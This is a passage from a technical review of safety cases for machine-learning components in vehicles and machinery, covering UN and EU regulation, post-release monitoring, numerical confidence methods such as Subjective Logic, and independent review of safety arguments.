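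AMLAS still seems the most useful of these documents for a developer deciding what to write, because it connects each piece of evidence to a claim. However, there is little evidence that it makes systems safer. Wolny and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that the empirical evidence for their value is weak, and attribute this to the cost of good experiments.

### Aviation and industrial machinery

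Aviation has no finished industry standard for machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has been working on one since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

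SAE has described ARP6983 as a process standard, so it will probably rely on objectives and development records, as DO-178C does, more than on a separate safety case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives for "learning assurance" in areas such as data and training. If the final documents don't explain why these objectives are enough, aviation standards will again lack warrants, this time without decades of experience to suggest that the objectives work.

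The group that maintains IEC 61508 is also responsible for two documents on AI, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Locherer and colleagues list TR 5469 among the standards that mandate a safety argument, but Wolny and colleagues find that neither document covers safety cases. Wolny and colleagues are probably right about TR 5469, because an ISO technical report gives information and can't impose requirements. They add that safety cases are exceptional in machinery manufacturing, so a factory robot could meet the usual standards without one.

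### UN rules on automated driving

The UN has gone further than aviation by making the safety case a condition of approval. On 24 June 2026, its forum on vehicle rules established GTR 26, a global technical regulation on automated driving. Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for it and three countries abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The forum also adopted UN Regulation 185, which sets the same technical requirements under a different treaty.

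Manufacturers must submit a safety case and have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life. They must also test in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitor their cars after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft set no quantitative performance requirements. It required, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

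The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this benchmark, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One company could compare its cars with crash statistics and another with a computer model of an attentive driver, and both could comply even if one comparison was much easier to pass.

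Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argued in comments on the draft that the benchmark needs objective criteria, and warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". This is a particular danger in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly investigates defects after cars are on the road. The US regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries are expected to start incorporating a global regulation into their own rules, but may give notice that they can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt this one.

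Regulators are still working out how to assess compliance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain submitted a paper in September 2026 listing requirements in Regulation 185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan has proposed a review of whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or why they crash. It is reasonable for a new regulation to need such fixes, but until they are made, approval will depend even more on the assessor.

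### The presumption of conformity in EU law

EU product laws set broad requirements, and the European Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the technical details. If the Commission is satisfied with the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the standard a harmonised one with legal effect. The European Ombudsman explains that manufacturers who rely on such a standard automatically count as complying with the corresponding law. This presumption of conformity applies under the Machinery Regulation and, for high-risk AI systems, under the AI Act.

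The law presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements. Concluding that the product is safe requires a further argument that meeting those requirements makes it safe. Wolny and colleagues looked for a structured argument of this kind in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and found none. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, national authorities can demand action on a high-risk system that still presents a risk even though it complies with the Act.

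A harmonised standard can also remove the need for an outside assessment. Wolny and colleagues give the example of a learned system that detects people near a machine and doesn't keep learning after sale. Under the 2025 rules, if no harmonised standard covered the product, its manufacturer might need a third-party assessment, and the system would then count as high-risk under the AI Act. If a standard did cover it, the manufacturer could avoid both the assessment and the stricter requirements. A weak standard could therefore leave the system with less scrutiny than if there were no standard.

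The standards for the AI Act are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists their absence among the bottlenecks that emerged in consultations on simplifying the Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that by summer 2026 the first standard, on quality management, had passed its formal vote and was awaiting publication. The Commission still had to approve it before it could give a presumption of conformity.

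To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, decided that some delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if an earlier consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary. Rushby gave one of the better reasons to trust a standard, that many people with different points of view have examined it, and the measure weakens that reason. Reviewers could find a serious flaw, and the standard could still give manufacturers a presumption of conformity before anyone corrects it.

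The EU has also postponed the requirements themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law published on 24 July 2026, set new dates for them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law also moved machinery out of the group of products that must meet the AI Act's requirements directly.

| AI system | Where its requirements are | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
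| Safety components in products such as lifts | AI Act and the law on that product | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in machinery | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added requirements for AI | By 2 August 2028 |

The change should spare machinery manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until its new AI requirements apply, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity for machinery, but only once those standards are ready, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026).

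The AI Act's direct requirements have never applied to cars, because cars have their own approval law. Meeting the Act's standards therefore won't give an automated car a presumption of conformity, so the car's safety case matters more.

### Monitoring after release

A safety case includes claims about what will happen on the road, so experience there can show that some of them are false. UL 4600 calls for developers to define safety performance indicators that can reveal this. Unlike an ordinary performance measure, each indicator is tied to a particular claim. In Locherer and colleagues' example, the claim is that a detector won't miss a person in many successive video frames, and five misses in a row show that the claim has failed, even if the detector's average accuracy is excellent.

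A car usually can't detect that it has missed a pedestrian. If it detects someone late, engineers can review the recording and count the frames in which the person was already visible. But if it never detects them, the indicator stays at zero unless another sensor or a human reviewer detects the miss. An indicator that relies on the same detector as the claim can therefore be falsely reassuring.

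Indicators based on near-misses give earlier warnings but are less reliable. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation from October 2026 that tested several of these indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for spotting trends in a large fleet, but most individual alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

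The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical occurrences quickly and broader trends periodically. Consumer Reports points out that regulators also need to know how far the cars have driven, because ten crashes in a million kilometres is a hundred times the rate of ten in a hundred million. A single event on the road can disprove a claim that something never happens, but confirming that it is rare enough takes the same enormous distances as testing before release.

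A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 overturned such a claim. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the road, but the pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about six metres.

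Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. In its recall report, it estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a five-million-mile test would have had a 61% to 95% chance of including no such collision. More driving would probably not have revealed the problem in time, but an engineer could have found it without any driving by asking when pulling over might be dangerous. Monitoring also depends on honest reporting. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the US regulator and later paid a penalty for this.

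### What an update does to the argument

Fixing a problem creates a new version of the software, and the evidence in the safety case is about the old one. Engineers don't necessarily have to start again. Suppose the old and new versions of a detector give different outputs in a fraction f of encounters. Even if the new version is wrong every time they differ:

**new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + f**

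Engineers can estimate f by running both versions on recordings. If the versions agree on all of 10,000 representative encounters, f is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the old detector's miss rate was 0.39%, the new one's is at most about 0.42%, which still satisfies a limit of 0.5%. But the same test provides almost no evidence about whether the car fails to react more than once in 2 million encounters, as in BMW's example of a stopped vehicle. An update meant to change the detector's behaviour will also produce differences, which engineers have to examine individually.

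The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Retraining that the provider planned from the beginning doesn't count. Excluding it is reasonable if the original safety argument includes reasons why the system will stay safe after retraining, but much less so if it only lists retraining as a planned change.

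A Dutch proposal from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would go further for vehicles. Regulators would oversee a company's processes for data, training, testing and changes, and wouldn't need to re-approve each update to a model. This would be practical for systems that change every few weeks. But regulators would then presume that each new version is safe because the company had followed an approved process, and that presumption is weakest for AI components.

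## Locating and measuring doubt in a safety argument

A regulator reading the safety case for a pedestrian detector has to decide how much to trust it, and the developers have to decide which part to improve first. A general sense of doubt doesn't help with either decision. Engineers can attach each doubt to a particular step in the argument, which is fairly uncontroversial. Some also try to express the total doubt as a number, but this is controversial.

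### Attaching doubts to the argument

Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed in 2011 that engineers write separate safety and confidence arguments, and they also specified where to link the two. As *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes their method, the safety argument contains only claims, context and evidence. Engineers mark each assertion that needs defending with an "assurance claim point", which links to the part of the confidence argument that defends it. The bicycle argument from the first section has all three kinds of assertion.

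| What the argument asserts | Question for the confidence argument | In the bicycle argument |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Is the background information valid? | Has anyone altered the brakes since Saturday? |
| Evidence | Is the evidence trustworthy and appropriate? | Did the shop test this bicycle, and did it measure the distance properly? |
| Inference | Does the claim follow from what supports it? | Is a child who can stop within three metres safe on this route? |

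For each assertion, the confidence argument must include grounds for believing it, any remaining doubts and the reasons those doubts are too small to cause concern. For the brake test, the parent might point to the mechanic's signature, admit that the test was done on a dry floor and add that the forecast is dry.

This keeps the main argument short and shows which step each doubt affects. It doesn't produce an overall score or reveal doubts that nobody has thought of, but it does force someone to examine every inference, including the arrows in a GSN diagram that are drawn without a stated reason.

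### Which doubts can have numbers

Some doubts are much easier to quantify than others. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* sorts them into four levels taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The last column applies the levels to the detector that missed 39 of 10,000 pedestrians in an earlier section.

| Level | What is uncertain | How people can express it | In the test of the detector |
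|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | Variance | Another 10,000 pedestrians would produce a slightly different number of misses. |
| 2 | What to believe, given the evidence | Probability or a confidence interval | The miss rate for pedestrians like these is probably between 0.28% and 0.53%. |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete enough | Subjective probability, or a theory that allows for missing evidence | The images may include too few rainy nights. |
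| 4 | Whether people understand what produces the outcomes | Mostly judgement in words, perhaps with a ranking | Nobody may know what makes a person hard to detect. |

Each level concerns doubt about the one before it. The confidence interval at level 2 is correct only if the images are a fair sample, which is a level 3 question. Judging that requires knowing which differences between images matter, which is a level 4 question. The paper defines a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels, meaning that people know enough to judge precisely.

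The paper then examines the argument for a pedestrian detector claim by claim. One claim is that the developers have defined the possible inputs well enough to write complete requirements and choose the data. The evidence for this claim is doubtful because nobody fully understands what counts as a pedestrian, which puts the doubt at level 4. If the developers listed 500 kinds of pedestrian and their images covered 498, the resulting 99.6% coverage would not account for any kinds missing from the list. The paper suggests narrowing the operating conditions, which reduces how much the developers need to know, and continuing to collect observations after release, which adds to what they know.

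Another claim is that safeguards around the network make up for its remaining weaknesses. One safeguard is a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. Suppose engineers test it on 1,000 such images and it rejects 950. They can be 95% confident that its rejection rate on images of this kind is between about 93.5% and 96.3%, which settles levels 1 and 2.

The paper places the remaining doubt at levels 3 and 4, because unfamiliar images are rare and hard to define. Many of the test images will therefore be synthetic, and the monitor may recognise these more easily than real ones. The paper recommends dedicated tests, including synthetic data, which would help if they covered new kinds of image. But ten times as many images of the same kind would only narrow the interval around a number whose relevance is still in doubt.

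### Opinions in Subjective Logic

Subjective Logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, is a method of calculating with opinions that include an explicit amount of ignorance. An opinion about a true-or-false claim has four parts:

- **Belief (b)** is the weight in favour of the claim.
- **Disbelief (d)** is the weight against it.
- **Uncertainty (u)** is the weight that the evidence doesn't commit either way.
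- **The base rate (a)** is the probability someone would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s observations count against it, then:

**b = r/(r + s + W)**

**d = s/(r + s + W)**

**u = W/(r + s + W)**

W controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and is normally 2 for a true-or-false claim. The expected probability is b + a × u, so the base rate a determines how much of the uncertainty u counts in the claim's favour.

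Suppose one detector finds 9 of 10 pedestrians and another finds 900 of 1,000. Both have a success rate of 90%, but the opinion about the first has a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while the opinion about the second has a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.002. Opinions also distinguish a detector that nobody has tested from one that found exactly 500,000 of 1,000,000 pedestrians. The expected probability is 0.5 for both, but the uncertainty is 1 for the untested detector and almost 0 for the other.

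Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate p is. Its height is proportional to:

**p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), where α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W**

If the base rate is 0.5 and W = 2, then with no evidence α and β are both 1 and the curve is flat. More evidence makes the curve narrower. Engineers can use the curve to find a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. The lower end of this range, the lower 95% bound, is a more cautious figure than the expected value.

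For a single set of test results, Subjective Logic is ordinary Bayesian statistics in a different notation. It becomes more useful when engineers want to combine test results with doubts about the tests.

### Discounting a test result

Suppose a detector's recall, the share of pedestrians it finds, must be at least 98%. The detector passes 39,800 test cases and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. The lower 95% bound is 99.4%, well above the target.

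These figures assume that the labels are right and the images are representative. A reviewer checks 1,000 labels and finds 997 correct. The team has no similar count for representativeness, so it examines where and when the images were recorded and assigns a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, combine such opinions by "trust discounting". Let the subscript X stand for the opinion about recall and T for the opinion about whether to trust the measurement. The discounted opinion is:

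**b = b_T × b_X**

**d = b_T × d_X**

**u = d_T + u_T + b_T × u_X**

The measurement counts only to the extent that people trust it, and the rest becomes uncertainty. Distrust of the labels doesn't become disbelief in the detector, because a wrong label doesn't show that the detector made a mistake. Applying the formulas twice, with a base rate of 0.5, gives:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower 95% bound |
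|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Discounted for labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Discounted for labels and representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The expected recall still meets the target, but the lower bound no longer does. An uncertainty of 0.015 is as much as would remain after about 131 fully trusted observations. Even a million more test cases of the same kind would leave the lower bound at about 96.3%, so the team has to improve the labels or the choice of images instead.

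The result is only as reliable as the opinions that go into it. The opinion about the labels comes from a count that someone else could repeat, but the 0.99 for representativeness is a judgement. It also doesn't specify how much worse the detector might perform if the images are unrepresentative. In the earlier example of a northern city in winter, a different share of darkness more than tripled the miss rate.

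The expected recall also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, half of the uncertainty counts as failure, which is harsh for a detector that finds nearly everyone. With a base rate of 0.98, the expected recall after both discounts would be about 99.5%, as if the doubts had made no difference.

Herd and Burton applied the method to a network that recognises construction signs. The network found 470 of 480 signs, a recall of about 98%, with a lower 95% bound of 95.6%. Discounting for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match its actual accuracy, reduced the bound to 94%. They also varied how much of the specified operating conditions the data covered. With 90% coverage, the lower bound fell to 70%.

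Herd and Burton conclude that people should assume a recall of at most 94% instead of the measured 98%. The lower figure is a sensible precaution, but it does not measure how the network performs on the road. They acknowledge that empirical studies still need to show how well the discounted figures match the actual statistical uncertainty.

### From assumptions to guarantees

Trust discounting adjusts one piece of evidence. A safety case also has to get from several opinions to one about the top claim. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, do this by treating the safety contract, which promises certain behaviour under certain assumptions, as a conditional statement. The ordinary probability version is the law of total probability:

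**P(guarantee) = P(assumptions hold) × P(guarantee if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(guarantee if they fail)**

Subjective Logic has an equivalent operation for opinions, called conditional deduction. It requires opinions on three questions: whether the assumptions hold, whether the system works when they do, and whether it works when they don't. To answer the third, developers have to consider what happens outside the conditions they planned for. An argument that covers only the first two could look complete while leaving those situations out.

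In the paper's example, a car drives itself on a motorway and must hand control back to the driver at construction sites. A network therefore has to recognise construction signs. The guarantee is that it doesn't miss any, under the assumptions that the camera works properly and the weather is within the specification.

Herd and colleagues formed the three opinions in different ways. They based the opinion about the network on test results, in which it recognised 500 signs and missed 10. They had no measurements for the assumptions, so they converted a judgement of "very likely true with high confidence" into numbers using a scale from Jøsang's book. They assumed that nothing was known about a safeguard that would detect violated assumptions and switch the system off, so their opinion about it was entirely uncertainty.

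| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold. | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| If they hold, the network recognises the signs. | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| If they fail, the safeguard works. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The function meets its safety requirements. | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

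The top claim has an expected value of 98%, almost the same as the network's test result. But its uncertainty is over 20 times as large as the test result's, because the developers have only a rough judgement about the assumptions and know nothing about the safeguard. Finding out whether the safeguard works would reduce this uncertainty much more than testing the network on more signs, which would barely change it.

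The argument's structure is probably more valuable than the final number. Reviewers can see from its diagram, without any calculation, that the argument needs a claim about what happens when the assumptions fail, and that nobody has supported that claim yet.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

Engineers have also tried to calculate confidence with Bayesian networks, which represent claims and sources of doubt as nodes, with links showing which affect which. According to Herd and Burton, Denney, Pai and Habli give each node in their version five possible levels of confidence, from very low to very high. People assign probabilities to these levels for the basic sources of doubt, and the network calculates the probabilities for the other nodes.

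A Bayesian network can represent doubts that share a cause. If the same annotators labelled the training and test images, for example, one node for their reliability can affect the claims about both. The probabilities are hard to obtain, however. A claim that depends on three others, each with five levels, has 125 combinations, and few teams will have data on any of them. Denney and colleagues themselves warn that choosing the initial probabilities is problematic when people have only subjective judgement to rely on.

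Dempster–Shafer theory, one of the foundations of Subjective Logic, also lets people leave some of their belief uncommitted. Ayoub and colleagues use it to assess both how sufficient and how insufficient each part of an argument is, because looking only for support encourages confirmation bias. Critics have focused on Dempster's rule, the theory's method for combining opinions, which can give strange results when the opinions conflict.

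Suppose two engineers investigate why a detector missed a pedestrian. One is 99% sure the cause was bad labels and gives the camera 1%. The other is 99% sure it was the network's design and also gives the camera 1%. Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs, discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up what remains to total 1. The camera is the only cause both engineers consider possible, so the rule scales its product from 0.0001 to 1. The camera becomes the certain cause, although both engineers thought it very unlikely.

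Jøsang defends the rule by arguing that people have applied it to the wrong kind of problem. The rule makes sense if each engineer has reliably ruled out the causes they give no belief to, because then only the camera is left. Subjective Logic has different operators for different situations to avoid this mistake, but engineers still have to choose the right one, and a safety case should justify their choice.

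### Separate opinions for separate situations

A single opinion about a detector can hide large differences in its performance between day and night. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating conditions into situations, such as a dry, calm day or a wet, windy night, and form a separate opinion for each. They combine these with opinions about how often each situation occurs, using conditional deduction to calculate an overall opinion. Engineers can collect the evidence while the component runs in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but doesn't control the car.

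In the earlier example, a detector missed 9 of 9,000 pedestrians in daylight and 30 of 1,000 in the dark. A single opinion covering both conditions would give an expected recall of 99.6%. Separate opinions give 99.9% for daylight and 96.9% for darkness, so the developers can see that the detector performs worse in the dark.

It may not always be clear which situation the car is in, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations. If the probability of darkness at dusk is 70%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.7 of a failure to the opinion for darkness and 0.3 to the one for daylight. This is reasonable if the probabilities are right, but if the system often mistakes dark scenes for light ones, CUBICS will assign some failures to the wrong situation.

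Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to an object detector trained on a large set of driving images. The separate opinions revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. This is useful for deciding what data to collect, even if no one trusts the overall opinion.

Dividing the conditions more finely makes each situation more uniform but leaves less evidence about each one. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and darkness, produce 1,024 situations. If engineers spread 40,000 test cases evenly among them, each situation gets about 39. With a base rate of 0.5, even 39 successes and no failures give an expected recall of 97.6%, below the 98% target.

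CUBICS also combines the opinions about conditions as if they were independent, but rain and strong wind often occur together. Like any weighting by condition, it misses differences that nobody has noticed, such as umbrellas.

### Updating confidence after release

Opinions can also change as a system operates. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) connects claims in a safety case to safety performance indicators, the measurements UL 4600 uses to reveal false claims. In its example, a detector for traffic cones at construction sites found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests before release.

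With so much earlier evidence, a standard Bayesian update would respond slowly to a new problem. If the detector missed ten cones in a row, its expected recall would fall only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately use a different rule, in which confidence grows gradually while the indicator stays within its limit, but a violation immediately turns some of the belief in the claim into disbelief.

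This makes sense for an alarm, since ten misses in a row may mean that conditions have changed and the old tests no longer apply. But the result is no longer a standard statistical estimate of recall, so a regulator shouldn't read 90% confidence as a 10% chance of failure. The demonstration also ran in a simulator that provided the true position of every cone, which wouldn't be available on a real road.

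Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use "first-order confidence" for how much of an opinion is committed to belief or disbelief, and "second-order confidence" for how narrow the opinion's Beta distribution is. Both can be high for a claim that is almost certainly false, so anyone who reports "99% confidence" in a safety case needs to explain what the number means.

### The case against numerical confidence

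Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers who called reliance on standards an unplanned experiment, published a detailed criticism of such methods in 2017. They argued that the numbers lack a clear interpretation and that the methods give seemingly inconsistent results in some examples, according to the summary in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025).

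The traffic-sign calculation has a problem of this kind. Nobody knew anything about the safeguard, so its expected value was 0.5. Putting the expected values from the table into the law of total probability gives:

**0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 0.936**

The published expected value is 0.98. The difference comes from the base rate. The top claim has a belief of 0.890 and an uncertainty of 0.092, so a base rate of 0.5 would also give 0.936. An expected value of 0.98 requires a base rate of about 0.98, which counts nearly all of the uncertainty as success. In effect, the calculation gives an unexamined safeguard about the same success rate as the tested network.

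If the safeguard is as good as the network, it hardly matters whether the assumptions hold. Suppose the developers became much less sure about the camera and put the probability that it works at only 50%. The expected value would then be:

**0.5 × 0.979 + 0.5 × 0.98 ≈ 0.98**

A serious new doubt would leave the headline figure unchanged. Herd, Zacchi and Burton do emphasise the lower bound of 89.6% and point out that the uncertainty is significant, but this bound also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, it would be about 80%. A reader who sees only the final opinion can't tell that the choice of base rate made a difference of about ten percentage points.

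Errors like this are hard to notice because 98% looks plausible. Someone who knows how the car works would quickly object to the assumption that the untested safeguard nearly always works, but that assumption is only implicit in the calculation.

### Replies to the criticism

Some researchers have responded by developing better formulas. Herd, Zacchi and Burton accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it calculates, and say that people need to identify doubts about the evidence and include them in the argument. This deals well with carelessness about the inputs, but not with operators and base rates that affect the result in ways most readers won't see.

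Bloomfield and Rushby mostly put numbers in the claims rather than in the confidence assessment. A claim might be that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000 per year, with a statistical analysis as its evidence. People then judge whether the argument for that claim is sound. For the pedestrian detector, the claim could be that recall on images like those in the test is at least 98%. The 39,800 successes support this claim very well. It would be a separate claim that the labels are right, and another that the images represent the street, each with its own argument.

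This matches Dow's levels, because the statistics cover levels 1 and 2 and people handle most of the rest in words. It also keeps readers from giving an estimate of 0.99 for representativeness the same weight as 40,000 test results.

Hafver and colleagues avoid numerical confidence altogether. They treat a claim as true or false only if people have strong knowledge about it, and as uncertain otherwise. Knowledge is strong if it meets four conditions:

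- The evidence consistently points in one direction, and people have looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is clear and uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy, or another trusted party has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

Their rule for warrants, the reasons that connect sub-claims to the claims above them, is that a claim has the same status as its sub-claim if the warrant is true. If the warrant is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain, however good the evidence.

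One example is a learned system that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it performs as well as human experts who inspect the structure in person. The example assumes strong evidence that the system finds as many cracks as experts do in the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and the top claim is uncertain because nobody has resolved this doubt. A numerical method could have averaged the doubt with the excellent test results and produced a reassuring score.

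The drawback is that the method doesn't distinguish between large and small doubts, since a single uncertain step anywhere in a chain of required claims makes the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainties. But some uncertainty will always remain for a pedestrian detector in a city, so people have to decide how much to tolerate. They can treat a doubtful claim as an assumption if somebody can reliably enforce it or detect when it fails, but that isn't possible for every doubt. Hafver and colleagues also note that nobody has yet validated the method on real cases.

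### What numbers can still do

A numerical confidence score makes a poor pass mark. A regulator who required a score of 95% would encourage developers to adjust base rates and judgements until they reached it, and two safety cases with the same score could have very different weaknesses.

Numbers are more useful for deciding which doubt to reduce first, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using probabilities for whole arguments in the same way. In the recall example, the team can recalculate the lower bound of 96.3% under different conditions.

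| Change | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|
| A million more test cases of the same kind | 96.3% |
| Certainty that the labels are correct | 97.2% |
| Certainty that the images are representative | 98.2% |

On these figures, the team should work on representativeness first, because no other single change raises the bound above the 98% target. This result is useful even if the bound is not exactly 96.3%, but it depends on the team's belief of 0.99 in representativeness. With a belief of 0.999, the labels would be the larger source of doubt. The team should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible values and ask someone outside the project whether 0.99 was reasonable.

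## Independent review of safety arguments

Developers who collected a set of street images are badly placed to judge whether those images represent the street. If they didn't think of people with umbrellas when they planned the collection, they probably won't think of them when they write the safety case, though someone who had no part in the work might. Safety standards therefore require some independent checking, but they generally give more detail about who should check than about what that person should question.

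### Independence in existing standards

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which assessors investigate the system and judge whether it is safe enough. The safety integrity level (SIL) determines how independent the assessors must be from the developers.

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Another person |
| 2 | Another person, or another department if the system is novel or complex |
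| 3 | Another department, or another organisation if the system is novel or complex |
| 4 | Another organisation |

New technology and a lack of experience with similar designs both count as reasons for the stricter option, so a learned component will usually need it.

ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels, A to D, with D the strictest. It requires no functional safety assessment at level A and only recommends one at level B. At level C, the assessor must come from outside the team and have a different immediate boss. At level D, the assessor must also be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but can still work for the same company.

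DO-178C requires independence for only some objectives. Developers must meet 30 of the 71 Level A objectives with independence, but only two of the 26 at Level D. For most of these, a colleague who didn't produce the item can provide the independence. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to make sure that developers correct any problems the staff find.

British defence projects have long used an independent safety auditor, a person or team from a separate organisation. The auditor should judge whether the results of the safety work are valid, as well as whether people followed the plan.

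### Compliance, evidence and argument

An independent reviewer can check compliance, evidence or the argument, and a system that passes one of these checks can fail the others.

| Check | Question | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the developers do what the standard requires? | Is there an approved test report? |
| Evidence | Are the results correct? | Are the labels right, and did the version in the car produce these results? |
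| Argument | If the results are correct, is the system safe enough? | Does a low miss rate on these images mean that the car won't hit people? |

Compliance is easier to check than the evidence or the argument because the standard lists what reviewers need to ask. Reviewers can check the evidence by repeating some of the work. For example, if they relabel 300 images chosen at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. To check the argument, they have to think of ways the car could be dangerous even if every result is correct, and no standard can list these in advance.

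Reviewers can't judge evidence entirely separately from the argument it supports. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, propose that the only way to decide whether evidence is sufficient is to consider how well it addresses a specific claim. For example, a test on 10,000 daylight images may be sufficient for a claim about how a system performs in daylight but useless for one about how it performs at night.

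### A review step by step

Tim Kelly of the University of York published a staged method for reviewing assurance arguments in 2007, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group included it in the 2018 version of its GSN standard. Reviewers first make sure that they understand the argument and that it is complete enough to judge, and only then criticise it. This keeps them from spending time on test results that support an irrelevant claim.

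Suppose a reviewer receives this fragment of a safety case:

- **Claim 1:** The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe for city driving.
  - **Claim 2:** The detector reliably recognises pedestrians. *Evidence:* a test report with 39 misses in 10,000 encounters.
  - **Claim 3:** The training images cover all relevant situations. *Evidence:* the image collection plan.
  - **Claim 4:** There are no other triggering conditions. *Evidence:* an issue log with no open entries.

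The reviewer starts by finding the claims and restating them in plain words. Vague terms make this difficult. "Reliably" has no number attached, so no test result could contradict it. "Acceptably safe" needs a criterion, and "city driving" needs specified speeds, weather and lighting. The reviewer might ask the developers to replace Claim 2 with "the detector misses at most 0.5% of pedestrians within 50 metres".

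The reviewer next checks the argument's structure. Every branch should end in evidence, no claim should support itself in a circle, and the developers should have written down the context, assumptions and warrants. The fragment passes the first two checks but has no warrant explaining why Claims 2, 3 and 4 are together enough for Claim 1. The reviewer should send it back at this point, because a reviewer who fills the gap mentally will approve an argument that the developers never made.

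To test the inferences, the reviewer assumes the three lower claims are true and asks how the car could still hit someone. The detector might miss the same person in many frames in a row, or the car might brake too late. As in the earlier example, most of the 39 misses might come from the few encounters in the dark. The reviewer also looks for weaknesses that several claims share, such as the use of the same annotators to label the training and test images.

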